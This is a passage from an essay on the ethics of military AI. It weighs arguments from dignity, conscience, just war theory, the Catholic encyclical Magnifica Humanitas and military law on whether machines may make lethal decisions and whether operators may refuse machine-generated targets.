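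Passion and routine can both contribute to the same atrocity. The soldiers at My Lai murdered people standing in front of them, in a war whose commanders wanted high body counts. Replacing those soldiers with machines might have removed the rage, if that is what drove them, but commanders would still have wanted high body counts, and machines would have made them easier to achieve. Heller's condition would rule out a weapon that broke the law more often than soldiers do, but commanders could still set very loose limits within their reading of the law.

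Renic and Schwarz's argument has a different problem, because routine also prevents deaths. A stricter routine might have saved the people in the Kunduz hospital, because the crew would not have taken off without the list of protected sites. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that armies need systems and that the laws of war are partly a system themselves. They object to "intensified systematization", in which classifying and eliminating people efficiently becomes the overriding aim. But we can't tell from their historical cases how much of the killing resulted from the method and how much from the policy behind it. The Nazis' efficient way of classifying prisoners, for example, was not the reason they decided on genocide.

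### Moral injury at a distance

Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. It can overlap with post-traumatic stress disorder, in which people typically relive a terrifying event and are constantly on guard. Moral injury involves guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal, and someone can suffer from it without having been in danger.

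Claude Eatherly, a former US Air Force pilot, played a fairly small part in the bombing of Hiroshima but felt immense guilt about it. He was a psychiatric patient when the German philosopher Günther Anders began writing to him. Anders feared that modern technology lets people contribute, like screws in a machine, to acts whose effects they can't imagine and wouldn't approve of if they could. Eatherly's guilt suggests that distance from the victims doesn't always protect the person who helped to kill them, although others have disputed how much of his illness was due to Hiroshima.

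Drone crews are the closest comparison for people who will fight with AI. They may be thousands of kilometres from their target, but they can watch a man for days, see him with his children, and then see what their missile did to him. Crews can develop post-traumatic stress even though nobody is shooting at them.

The rate of illness among drone crews is weak evidence about moral injury on its own, because crews often work long, irregular shifts, which can cause exhaustion and depression without any moral conflict. Comparing them with pilots who fly in their aircraft doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups differ in danger, working hours and what they see. A better study would compare drone crews who have killed with crews who worked the same shifts but only watched. Researchers would also have to ask directly about guilt and shame, which a count of stress disorders could miss.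 They would have to promise confidentiality too, because pilots may fear that a diagnosis will end their careers.

The operator of a targeting support system sees much less than a drone crew, perhaps only a name, a score and a picture of a roof. One prediction is that seeing less will protect him. Renic and Schwarz quote Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue that autonomous weapons can spare soldiers moral injury by relieving them of the burden of killing. The laboratory studies in which people felt less responsible when they worked with an AI fit this prediction, at least for the moment of the decision. Autonomous weapons could also reduce the number of people who have to take part in killing.

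The opposite prediction is that AI will create new kinds of injury. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on teams of soldiers and machines, argues that people can become "enmeshed" with the machines in ways that expose them to moral harm. Suppose the operator who approved the strike on the bus driver reads the names of the driver's children a year later. Unlike Kunce's Marines, who could at least say that they had looked at the man they killed, he would have to admit that he had hardly looked.

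He may also have done it many times. If the army killed 500 people he had approved from a list with a precision of 90%, he would know that about 50 of them were killed by mistake, but not which ones. An infantryman who shoots the wrong person usually has one victim to remember, and it isn't obvious which man will find it harder to live with what he did.

Both predictions could be true of the same operator, who may feel little on the night of the strike and a great deal once he learns who died. Researchers who questioned operators at the end of their service might then conclude that software had protected them, but find the reverse if they questioned the same people ten years later. The result would also depend on whether the army investigates its strikes, because operators who never hear about their mistakes have less reason to feel guilty.

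### When guilt is fitting

A drug that stopped soldiers from feeling guilty about anything they did in war would greatly reduce moral injury, both among soldiers who had done nothing wrong and among those who had shot prisoners. Few people would think it good that the second group felt better, because their guilt was fitting. Software that keeps victims out of sight may have some of the same effect, even if nobody designed it to.

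It is clearly good to spare soldiers guilt by sparing their victims. A sensor that saved the man with the shoe would also have spared Kunce's team the guilt. It is also good to help a soldier who blames himself for a death he couldn't have prevented, though some regret still seems right. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but we would think it strange if he felt no worse than a passer-by.

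An operator who checked everything he could before approving the wrong target is in much the same position as the lorry driver. An operator who spent only 20 seconds checking is not, unless his commanders gave him no chance to do more. Telling him that the software made the decision might comfort him, but it would be false.

Warranted guilt doesn't have to ruin anyone's life. The operator can admit what he did, tell investigators about the list and help to correct it. An army also can't tell from the rate of moral injury alone whether AI has been good for its soldiers. The rate could fall because fewer civilians die, which would be better for everyone, but it could also fall while the number of wrongful deaths stays the same, perhaps because operators know less about what they have done.

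That ignorance would also make operators worse at their work. On Vallor's account, people learn to judge well by finding out when they were wrong. An army that hides the results of its strikes to protect its operators takes away feedback that would help them spot the next wrong name on the target list. But an operator who learns that he approved the death of a family will probably suffer for it, so an army that shows operators the results should first arrange care for them and a way to correct the list.

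## Must the decision to kill be made by someone with a conscience?

Unlike a soldier, an autonomous weapon can't feel guilty about killing someone. Heller does not consider this an objection to a weapon that kills fewer civilians than soldiers do and breaks the law no more often.

We can test that view with a case in which nothing goes wrong. An enemy conscript is washing in a stream two kilometres behind the front, with no civilians nearby. An autonomous drone identifies him as a soldier, as reliably as a good human soldier would, and kills him. He was a lawful target, and the commander who released the drone is ready to take responsibility for the killing. Is it worse that a machine killed him than if a sniper had?

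Philosophers, lawyers and theologians have given four main reasons for thinking that the decision to kill must be made by someone with a conscience. These concern the dignity of the conscript who is targeted, the reasons for killing him, the judgement that an attack requires, and the chance that a human sniper would have let him live.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, was the UN's expert on unlawful killings when he called on states in 2013 to suspend work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed how to deal with them. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, argued that machines should not have the power to kill people even if they become better than humans at choosing targets. His argument runs roughly as follows:

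1. A person whom an enemy may lawfully kill still has a right to dignity, so others must treat him as an individual whom nobody can replace.
2. Killing him is compatible with that right only if a human being has considered whether force is really necessary in this case.
3. A machine can't consider this, because it can't grasp what a life is or what it means to end one.
4. An army that leaves the decision to a machine therefore violates his dignity.

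Human Rights Watch supports the third step by pointing out that machines aren't living beings. Peter Asaro adds the legal argument that commanders have the authority to use lethal force only if they apply their minds to it. They never had the authority to kill without thinking, so they can't delegate it to a machine. If Asaro is right, the conscript's death was arbitrary in the legal sense and violated his right to life as well as his dignity.

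Heyns compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. A legislature that requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria is deciding on the deaths of people it knows nothing about, and many lawyers think this violates the right to life. Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The judges relied partly on the dignity of the people on board, although shooting down the plane might have saved many people on the ground.

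These comparisons don't fit the conscript very well. A criminal court judges what the accused has done, and the people on the airliner were mostly innocent passengers. But the law lets a sniper kill the conscript because he belongs to the enemy's army, even if he has never fired a shot and hates the war. So soldiers are already killed for matching a description, even when a human makes the decision.

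Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, makes a related reply in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). She accepts that these weapons offend against dignity in several ways but points out that other weapons do too. A landmine can't grasp what a life is, and an artillery officer who shells a trench hasn't considered each man in it individually. If dignity requires someone to do that, it rules out most of modern warfare, but if it only requires someone to decide that attacking those men is necessary, a commander who sends a drone against them can meet it. Sharkey concludes that opponents of autonomous weapons shouldn't rely on dignity alone.

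Heyns partly agrees. He thinks a human has to deliberate at some point in the decisions that lead to an attack, but not necessarily every time a weapon fires, so his argument may not apply to the drone at the stream. If the commander sent it to search one valley for ten minutes, knowing that an enemy company was camped there, he made a decision about those men. But he didn't make a decision about anyone in particular if he released it over a whole province for a month.

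Despite these difficulties, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that campaigners put dignity first. It argues that a campaign based on the danger to civilians implies that machines may kill any number of soldiers if civilians stay safe, and that better technology could remove the danger. Both points are correct and explain why campaigners need an argument like Heyns's, but they don't show that the argument is sound.

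People at risk may also care more about surviving than about who decides. If using drones instead of soldiers cut a villager's risk of dying from 2% to 1%, she would have an excellent reason to prefer the drones. Heyns replies that the right to life protects a dignified life, not just biological survival. Someone facing a machine can't hope to appeal to its humanity, and Heyns thinks living with this prospect harms people even if they are never attacked. That harm may be real, but few parents would double their children's risk of dying to avoid it.

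Heyns is also concerned about the dignity of the people in whose name the machine kills, because being a moral agent involves choosing whether to kill and answering for that choice. The villager's preference doesn't refute this concern, since the concern isn't about her. But letting more villagers die so that the attacking country can keep its moral agency would be hard to justify to them.

### The right reasons

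Imagine a soldier who joined the army because he wanted to kill people of a race he hates, but who follows every rule and attacks only lawful targets. A second soldier is a sociopath who obeys the same rules but doesn't care about the moral reasons for them. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think this unease also applies to autonomous weapons:

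1. Someone who kills in war should do it for the right reasons, such as protecting people from an unjust attack. If he doesn't, there is something wrong with the killing even if the target is lawful.
2. To act for a reason, one has to see some fact as counting in favour of the act.
3. A machine can't see facts in that way, however well it responds to them.
4. There is therefore always something wrong with letting an autonomous weapon decide to kill someone.

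Recruiters can't identify every sociopath, so armies end up with a few. Purves and colleagues think this is regrettable but very different from deliberately filling an army with sociopaths, which they compare to deploying autonomous weapons.

They accept that, despite their objection, using a weapon could be right overall if it made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also accept an awkward implication about landmines. Their objection applies to a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which doesn't choose. They nevertheless think that sparing civilians would count in favour of the mine that chooses.

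The usual reply is that an act's motive doesn't affect whether it is permissible. If the racist shoots a man who is about to throw a grenade into a field hospital, his motive is ugly, but his comrades have no reason to stop him. The man with the grenade also suffers no greater wrong than if a decent soldier had shot him. The motive affects what we should think of the soldier, and a drone has no character to judge.

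This reply can be reconciled with the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes the two bombers by what they intend. The doctrine concerns what an attacker is trying to achieve, and a commander who releases a drone can be trying to achieve the right thing. Nobody objects to a rifle on the grounds that bullets don't act for moral reasons, and if the drone is also a tool, only the commander's reasons matter.

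Purves and colleagues could answer that the drone, unlike a bullet, selects whom to hit. The commander had a reason for releasing the drone, but he couldn't have had one for killing the man in the stream in particular, because he didn't know the man was there. The same is true of an officer who tells his platoon to shoot any enemy soldier who approaches a ridge, but a soldier on the ridge can see who is approaching and have his own reason for shooting.

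That difference is real, but it's hard to say how much it matters. Some of our unease about the sociopath probably comes from doubting that he will keep obeying the rules when his officers aren't watching. Years of testing might remove that doubt about a machine. The rest of the objection could be a reason to prefer a soldier over an equally accurate machine, but it would seldom outweigh saving many lives, as Purves and colleagues more or less accept.

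### Practical judgement

In March 2026, fourteen scholars writing as Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) submitted a brief to a US appeals court in a lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. They argued that autonomous weapons can never meet the conditions for fighting justly:

1. An act of war is just only if a human being judges, in the particular case, that the force is proportionate and that the attack respects the immunity of noncombatants.
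2. Such judgements are "prudential—not mere pattern matching".
3. An autonomous weapon attacks without a human judgement of this kind.
4. Its attacks therefore can't be just, however accurate they are.

"Prudential" here refers to prudence in Aquinas's sense, the virtue of working out what to do in a particular situation, rather than to caution. Prudence depends on experience and good character as well as intelligence. An officer who knows that an attack must be proportionate still needs prudence to decide whether destroying a certain bridge is worth the likely deaths of the people living beside it.

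The scholars hold that autonomous weapons fail the conditions of just war "by definition", so better software wouldn't change their conclusion. They point out that this makes their position stricter than Anthropic's, which rests on the unreliability of current AI. They also object that these weapons obscure who is responsible and may speed up decisions until people can no longer take part. They consider these objections important but less authoritative than the argument from just war.

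Purves and colleagues support the second step without theology. Philosophers who disagree about most of ethics widely accept that no list of rules can replace the judgement needed to apply them. A trained model doesn't need such a list, but the fourteen scholars would answer that it still only matches patterns.

The distinction matters most in unfamiliar cases. Amanda Sharkey mentions children forced to carry rifles. A prudent soldier would see that "armed fighter" is a poor description of them, even if nobody had warned him about such children, whereas a model might go by the rifles alone. But we are imagining a machine that discriminates as well as a good soldier, so it would have to get these cases right too. The scholars would then have to explain why its judgement is still inadequate, probably by appealing to dignity or right reasons.

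The third step is also open to dispute, because a human can make the judgement when deploying the weapon. Suppose an officer wants to launch a Harpy to search a stretch of coast for the next 20 minutes. She checks that the only radars there are military and that no civilians are near them, and decides that destroying the radars is worth the risk. She has made both judgements the scholars require, although she doesn't know which radar the Harpy will hit.

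The scholars could reply that they object only to weapons without "meaningful human oversight", and that the officer exercised it. That would make their argument more plausible but much narrower. It would rule out releasing a weapon over a city for a month, but permit some weapons that the ICRC defines as autonomous. The scholars could then settle little "by definition", because people would still have to decide how specific the officer's judgement must be.

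One of the signatories, the theologian Charles Camosy, goes further in the Catholic University of America's interview *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*. He doubts that a swarm of drones deciding who lives and dies would be fighting a "war", because the Catholic tradition understands war as an essentially human activity. The tradition permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers because they are at war, so if the swarm's attack isn't part of a war, its users need another justification for the killing. But if the officer with the Harpy has made the judgements that the brief requires, she seems to be waging war like any other officer.

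### Mercy and refusal

A sniper who found the conscript in the stream might have decided not to shoot. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer discusses several soldiers who spared an enemy because he suddenly looked like an ordinary man. The writer Robert Graves, serving in the First World War, looked through his telescopic sight and saw a German taking a bath. He didn't want to shoot a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who fired. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot a man running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Walzer accepts that the rules of war allowed both Graves and Orwell to shoot.

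Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came across a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have earned him a high decoration. He escorted it to safety instead, so that other Germans wouldn't fire on it. The argument from such cases is:

1. The law sets an upper limit on killing, and people sometimes kill less than it allows because they feel pity.
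2. A machine feels no pity, so it attacks whenever its instructions tell it to.
3. If machines replace soldiers, they will kill some people whom soldiers would have spared.
4. This is a reason not to replace soldiers, even with machines that never mistake a civilian for a soldier.

Unlike the other arguments, this one depends on how many people die, so Heller would have to take it seriously. But nobody knows how many enemies soldiers spare. The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed after the Second World War that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in battle. Later historians found little sign that he had collected data to support this, and soldiers can also hold their fire out of fear rather than conscience.

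Mercy is unreliable too. Graves's sergeant didn't share his scruples and shot at the German in the bath. Soldiers may more readily pity people who resemble them, and emotions that sometimes lead to mercy can also lead to revenge. Sparing an enemy can also get other people killed. An American crew that got home safely, for example, could come back to bomb German cities.

An army could program its drones not to attack soldiers who are unarmed, undressed or far from the front. This might save more people than pity does, because the drones would follow the rule every time. But Heyns suspects that market pressure will lead to weapons that use as much force as the law allows. Programmers can also only write rules for the cases they think of. A rule about undressed soldiers might have saved the man in the bath, but probably nobody would have written one about a man holding up his trousers.

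Refusal matters even more when a government turns its army on its own people. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the troops into the city. His refusal alone didn't stop the army, but a ruler who relies on soldiers has to worry that many of them will refuse. With autonomous weapons, he would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Human Rights Watch warns that the mere threat of such weapons could frighten people away from protests.

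As a supporter of autonomous weapons could point out, a machine that discriminated as well as a good soldier would not fire on protesters either, but this holds only while its instructions stay the same. A ruler can order technicians to change those instructions, which he can't do with the consciences of thousands of soldiers.

That is the strongest practical reason for keeping people involved in decisions to kill. It holds even if soldiers are no wiser than machines, as long as the ruler doesn't control their consciences.

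### Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV drew on several of these arguments in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) about AI and human dignity. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers in the industrial age, and presented it ten days later (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

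CCJR (2026), an association of centres for Jewish–Christian relations, reprints several of Leo's numbered paragraphs on war. In no. 197 he warns that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control, which conflicts with the principle that force must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. He wants the strictest ethical limits on developing and using military AI, but doesn't call there for an end to all of it.

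His main argument, in no. 198, is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concludes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". He also argues that technology which lets people attack without seeing a human face makes them more willing to fight, and that AI reduces victims to data.

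*Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI*, from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), summarises the limits in no. 200. An identifiable person must always be accountable, lethal force must stay under self-aware and responsible human control, and countries must work together to restrain the arms race and protect civilians.

Leo's argument in no. 198 doesn't depend on how often machines make mistakes, so it would cover the drone at the stream. It is open to the same reply as the scholars' brief, that a commander may have used his conscience when he released the drone. But Leo's concern about victims whose faces nobody sees extends to targeting support systems. B. formally decided to approve each name, but after 20 seconds he could hardly have recognised anyone on Lavender's list as a person.

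Leo also claims that AI "can only" bring about conflict more quickly and make it more impersonal. This prediction about how armies will use AI is harder to defend than his moral argument. A program that warns a pilot about children near the target might make an attack less impersonal.

### Is just war theory outdated?

In no. 192, Leo calls just war theory "outdated" because people have used it to justify any kind of war. This looks awkward both for the fourteen scholars, whose brief relies on that theory's rules of conduct, and for Leo, since last resort is one of the theory's traditional conditions for going to war.

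The passage rejects less than the word "outdated" suggests. Leo makes an exception for self-defence in the strictest sense. In a footnote, he recalls that the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, allows military defence under "rigorous conditions", and he warns against interpreting them so broadly that they permit preventive attacks. The Catechism describes those conditions as the traditional elements of just war doctrine. Leo therefore seems to reject using the theory to make excuses for war, while keeping much of its content.

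A person can also accept the rules of conduct in war without a theory of when to go to war. Someone who thinks every war is wrong can still believe that bombing a school is worse than bombing a barracks. Walzer similarly separates the question of when to go to war from the question of how to fight.

However, if only strict self-defence can justify force, soldiers on the attacking side have no justification for killing even the enemy's soldiers, as McMahan argues. For them, discrimination would only limit how much wrong they do. The scholars' brief doesn't have to settle this, because it argues that autonomous weapons fail to meet the rules of conduct even in a just war.

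### A Catholic case for military AI

A Catholic professor of intelligence and security studies at Augusta University responded to the encyclical in War on the Rocks. The professor doubts that just war theory is outdated, because aggressors still exist and fighting them sometimes prevents greater harm. The professor agrees with Leo that machines shouldn't make lethal decisions, but defends AI that helps people make them, subject to strong safeguards. Such systems might identify targets better, or detect civilians who have suddenly gathered around a target.

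The professor also argues that democracies have a duty to prepare, because if they give up military AI while ruthless enemies develop it, the vulnerable people Leo wants to protect will be in more danger. The professor admits that there isn't enough evidence that AI reduces civilian deaths, and that what has happened in Gaza and Iran makes Leo's warning more credible.

This position is compatible with no. 197, which calls for limits on military AI. But the argument about ruthless enemies could also justify autonomous weapons, if an enemy gained a large advantage by using them. Anyone who thinks an army should refuse them even then needs a separate moral argument, such as Leo's. The professor's safeguards would also have to ensure that people make the lethal decisions themselves and don't just approve a machine's.

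### The Martens clause and public conscience

International law also refers to conscience, in the Martens clause. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed the clause as a compromise at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where delegates disagreed about the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Under the modern version in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases that treaties don't cover remain under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

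At a minimum, the Martens Clause means that a new weapon isn't lawful just because no treaty mentions it. Some lawyers also use it to interpret unclear rules, and others think it can prohibit a weapon by itself. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But it couldn't conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance, so a ban on autonomous weapons based only on the clause would be open to challenge.

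If public conscience means public opinion, the survey by Jungherr and colleagues is relevant. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). One was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

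This system got the lowest rating in every country, and support fell most sharply when AI used lethal force without human oversight. But the average was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The midpoint of the scale, which runs from 1 to 7, is 4, though the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place.) People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions rated the system lower. People who believed that AI benefits society rated it higher, and this association was about four times as strong.

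These results don't show a public conscience that forbids autonomous weapons. But they may overstate support, because the question described a defensive system, and "enemy units" could mean tanks as easily as a man washing in a stream. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would meet more principled opposition. The survey also left out Russia, Ukraine and Israel, and it predates the Minab strike and the encyclical.

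A respondent who quickly rates an imaginary defence system five out of seven also isn't exercising conscience, because they haven't judged a particular attack and won't have to answer for one. A better survey would describe a specific attack, such as the one on the conscript, and state how often soldiers and machines make mistakes. It would let people hear the arguments on both sides, then ask whether they would want the weapon used in their name.

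## May a soldier refuse to act on a machine's target?

An operator who distrusts a machine's target may have a commander telling him to approve it, while a survey respondent who dislikes a weapon can just give it a low rating.

Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish theologian who lectured on the law of war at Salamanca in 1539, argued that a soldier who is certain his ruler's war is unjust must not fight, even if ordered to, because no ruler can authorise anyone to kill the innocent. He thought this applied even if the soldier was mistaken, since it is a sin to act against one's conscience. But he thought a soldier who was only in doubt could obey.

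Vitoria thought a soldier could obey even if he doubted that a war was just, mainly because a ruler can't explain his policy to every subject, and a state whose soldiers all waited to be convinced might fall to its enemies. Likewise, a court officer may carry out a sentence while doubting that the judge got it right. Ordinary soldiers therefore don't have to investigate the causes of a war, though the ruler's counsellors do. But nobody can plead ignorance when the signs of injustice are obvious. Otherwise, Vitoria argued, the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's orders would have had an excuse.

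Some Catholics now expect more of ordinary soldiers. Angelus News' *Inaugural Catholic military conference draws 280 attendees* reports that Joe Capizzi, who lectures on just war, told the audience in November 2026 that everyone is invited to judge the morality of the wars they fight in.

### Doubting the war and doubting the target

Vitoria allowed soldiers in doubt to obey, but this doesn't cover an operator who can't see why the software marked a man, because Vitoria was writing about doubts over the war as a whole. When he discussed whom soldiers may kill in it, he put the burden of proof on the attacker and presumed farmers and other peaceful civilians innocent until someone showed otherwise. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I contains much the same presumption.

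Vitoria's reasons for obedience also apply poorly to the operator. His soldier defers to a ruler and counsellors who are supposed to have examined the case for war, and the court officer defers to a judge who has heard the evidence. An Israeli officer who accepted a name from Lavender's list without examining the evidence may have been acting on a name that no person had assessed.

The army could reply that its staff had tested a sample of the list, and that soldiers may often rely on an instrument they don't understand. The second point is right. Few sailors could explain how their ship's radar picks out an incoming missile, but they shouldn't wait for an explanation before responding to one. So an operator doesn't have to refuse a target just because he can't tell how the machine chose it. It matters more whether the tests covered cases like the one on his screen, and whether he can check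 the target another way.

Suppose a list has 100 names, and 74 of them are fighters. The operators don't know how the software works, but they can find out whether each phone has recently changed hands. This check removes 21 of the 26 people who aren't fighters and wrongly removes four fighters. That leaves 75 names, of which 70 are fighters, so the share of fighters on the list rises from 74% to about 93%. An operator who has time for such a check and skips it can't use the software's opacity as an excuse, because he didn't need to understand the software to find the mistake.

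If the operator has no time and no other evidence, he should ask for both. If his commander refuses, the operator still doesn't know whether the man is a fighter, so under the presumption of civilian status he should reject the target. He might accept less evidence if soldiers nearby will die unless someone acts at once, but a list of men to bomb in their homes rarely involves that kind of emergency.

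### Questioning a report and questioning a score

Soldiers have always acted on information they couldn't verify themselves. An intelligence report may identify a man as a target because an informant saw him at a meeting, and the operator who approves the strike has to trust whoever wrote it.

When an analyst writes a report identifying a target, someone can ask him how close the informant was, whether the informant could have confused two brothers, and whether he owes the target money. A good analyst will admit if part of the report is a guess, and may withdraw it when he hears a new detail, such as the bicycles outside. He also knows that he may have to account for the report to his superiors if the strike kills the wrong people. A machine's score of 0.9 comes with no such person unless the army has assigned someone to answer questions about it, withdraw it if necessary and account for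 it.

The difference between questioning a person and questioning a machine is smaller in practice than it sounds. A pilot who receives coordinates usually doesn't meet the analyst, who may have to keep his source secret even from other officers. Informants also lie, sometimes to get a rival killed. An engineer can question software in a way he can't question a person, by removing the phone records from a suspect's file and running the model again. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the case against the suspect depends heavily on those records, and the operator knows to check them.

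Adding a chatbot doesn't solve the problem, because a language model's fluent answers about a target may not describe how another program calculated the score. An operator who accepts a plausible summary may wrongly believe that he has tested the evidence.

Someone with the authority to stop the strike should be able to question the source beforehand, though that person doesn't have to be the operator. Without such a person, trusting the score is quite unlike trusting a colleague's report.

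### Rejecting a target and disobeying an order

An operator whose job includes rejecting bad targets isn't disobeying when he rejects one. He disobeys only if his commander has ordered him to approve it, or if he refuses to do the job at all. An army that says its people make the final decisions has to treat rejections as ordinary work. If it removes operators from their posts for rejecting too many targets, it has in effect ordered them to approve.

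Once there is an order, the law gives the operator a clear duty only in extreme cases. Military Times notes that US troops must disobey orders that are "manifestly" or "patently" unlawful. Article 33 of the Rome Statute covers soldiers who commit crimes under orders. Having obeyed an order excuses a soldier only if three things are all true:

- he had a legal obligation to obey;
- he did not know that the order was unlawful;
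- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes. American courts-martial apply a similar test. Orders are no defence if the accused knew they were unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lieutenant William Calley, the only soldier convicted for the killings at My Lai, said he had been following orders. A military appeals court upheld his conviction in 1973 because anyone of ordinary sense would know that soldiers may not kill unarmed people under their control.

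An Israeli court gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order after the Kafr Qasim massacre of 1956, when border police shot nearly 50 Arab villagers who hadn't heard about a new curfew. The judges wrote that such an order has something like a black flag flying over it. The police could see that the villagers were unarmed and coming home from work.

An operator looking at a name and a score sees no obvious sign that an order is unlawful. If it is, the reason may lie in a threshold that someone else set or in training examples in which civil servants were wrongly labelled as fighters. The file of a person listed by mistake looks the same as a real fighter's. The score also gives the operator a reason to think the strike is lawful, and most of the names on the list may well belong to fighters. A reasonable soldier could therefore approve the target without realising anything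 was wrong.

Even an order to approve every name without opening the files may not be manifestly unlawful. It probably breaks the duty to verify, but that duty requires only what is feasible, and the commander will say there was no time. Failing to take precautions is also not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute. But if the operator reports that a man on the list drives an ambulance and has nothing to do with the fighting, and the commander accepts this but orders the strike anyway, any reasonable soldier should recognise the order as criminal.

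These rules protect a soldier who obeys without checking the target better than one who checks and then obeys. An operator who discovers that a phone has changed hands, but approves the strike under orders, may lose his defence because of what he knew. If he never opened the file, he can truthfully say that he didn't know. A court might not excuse him if he deliberately avoided finding out, but that is hard to prove when his commander allowed 20 seconds per name.

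An operator with doubts should put them in writing and ask for a lawyer before he refuses outright. This gives the commander a chance to correct any mistake. It also makes it hard for the commander to claim later that he didn't know about the doubts, which affects both his responsibility and the operator's.

### Morally acceptable, at the soldier's peril

An operator can be certain that a strike is wrong but unable to show that the order is manifestly unlawful. Timothy Broglio, the Catholic archbishop for the US armed forces, addressed this kind of conflict in a BBC interview in January 2026, when President Trump was considering sending troops to Minneapolis and using force to seize Greenland. Broglio worried that soldiers might receive morally questionable orders, and said it would be "morally acceptable" to disobey an order that went against one's conscience, though this might put the soldier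 in an "untenable situation".

Broglio wasn't talking about AI, but his reasoning would also cover an operator who is convinced that a target is a civilian. He asks less of the operator than Vitoria, who held that a soldier who is certain *must* refuse. Broglio's caution is understandable, because he was speaking to people who could go to prison for taking his advice.

Brenner Fissell, a law professor at Villanova University, replied in Military Times that American law "does not track Catholic ethics". A soldier who disobeys does so "at his or her peril", because he can't know in advance whether a court will agree with him. The risks are roughly as follows:

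| If a court later finds the order | An operator who obeyed | An operator who refused |
|---|---|---|
| lawful | has committed no crime by obeying | can be punished for disobedience |
| unlawful, but not manifestly so | usually has a defence, unless he knew | should be acquitted of disobedience |
| manifestly unlawful | can be convicted of any crime he committed | did what the law required |

In the first two rows, obeying is the safer choice for the operator, and most machine-generated targets will fall into those rows. Armies have good reasons for this arrangement, since they can't function if soldiers refuse whenever they feel uneasy. But it means an army can't take a lack of refusals as evidence that its operators trust the targets.

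### Objecting to a war or a weapon

An operator who wants to avoid such orders altogether might apply for conscientious objector status. The United States grants this status only to people who sincerely oppose war in any form, for religious or moral reasons. They can leave the armed forces or, if they object only to fighting, move to noncombatant duties. Fissell points out that American law does not recognise selective objection, in which a soldier refuses a specific war or deployment.

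The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Gillette v. United States* in 1971. One of the two objectors, Louis Negre, was a Catholic soldier who believed he had to distinguish just wars from unjust ones and considered the war in Vietnam unjust. The court ruled against him by eight votes to one. The majority reasoned that objections to a particular war mix moral beliefs with political ones and may change as the war does. It added that officials would struggle to judge such claims consistently and might favour applicants who explained themselves better.

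That is a real difficulty, but the result is odd because the law exempts a pacifist who would never fight and punishes a soldier who follows Vitoria's advice about when to fight.

A soldier who would fire artillery but won't approve names from a targeting program isn't opposed to war in any form, so he doesn't qualify either. He can ask for another post, and a sensible commander might agree, but he has no right to one as a conscientious objector. The objections in *Gillette* are weaker in his case because he can still do other work, whereas a soldier who refuses the whole war is little use to an army that is fighting it. Many health services similarly let doctors decline to perform abortions and continue treating other patients.

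Some soldiers would claim a moral objection to get out of tasks they found boring or unpleasant. An army could deal with this by testing whether objections are sincere and giving objectors work that is no easier. If half its targeting officers objected, the army would have a harder problem and ought to find out why.

### Major Pfaff and Unit 8200

Germany has gone further than the United States in allowing soldiers to refuse orders. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff was working on a software project for the German armed forces when American and allied troops invaded Iraq. He considered the war illegal and feared that his work might support it, so he refused to continue. A military service court demoted him to captain, but in June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the demotion and cleared him of misconduct.

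German law requires soldiers to obey "conscientiously", and the judges took this to mean that soldiers must think about what they are doing. They held that the constitution's protection of conscience covers a professional officer who hasn't applied for recognition as a conscientious objector. They found that the officer had made a serious moral decision that he felt bound to follow, and they didn't examine whether his moral judgement was correct. They also had grave doubts about the legality of the war and of Germany's support for it. The army should offer a soldier in this position work that he can do in good conscience.

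The judgment shows that a court can assess a selective objection without deciding who is right about a war. A German officer could try to rely on it if he refused to approve targets from an opaque program, but he would be objecting to the method rather than the war, and the judges didn't have to consider that kind of objection. Pfaff was also a long way from any weapon, yet the court didn't treat that distance as proof that his conscience couldn't be involved.

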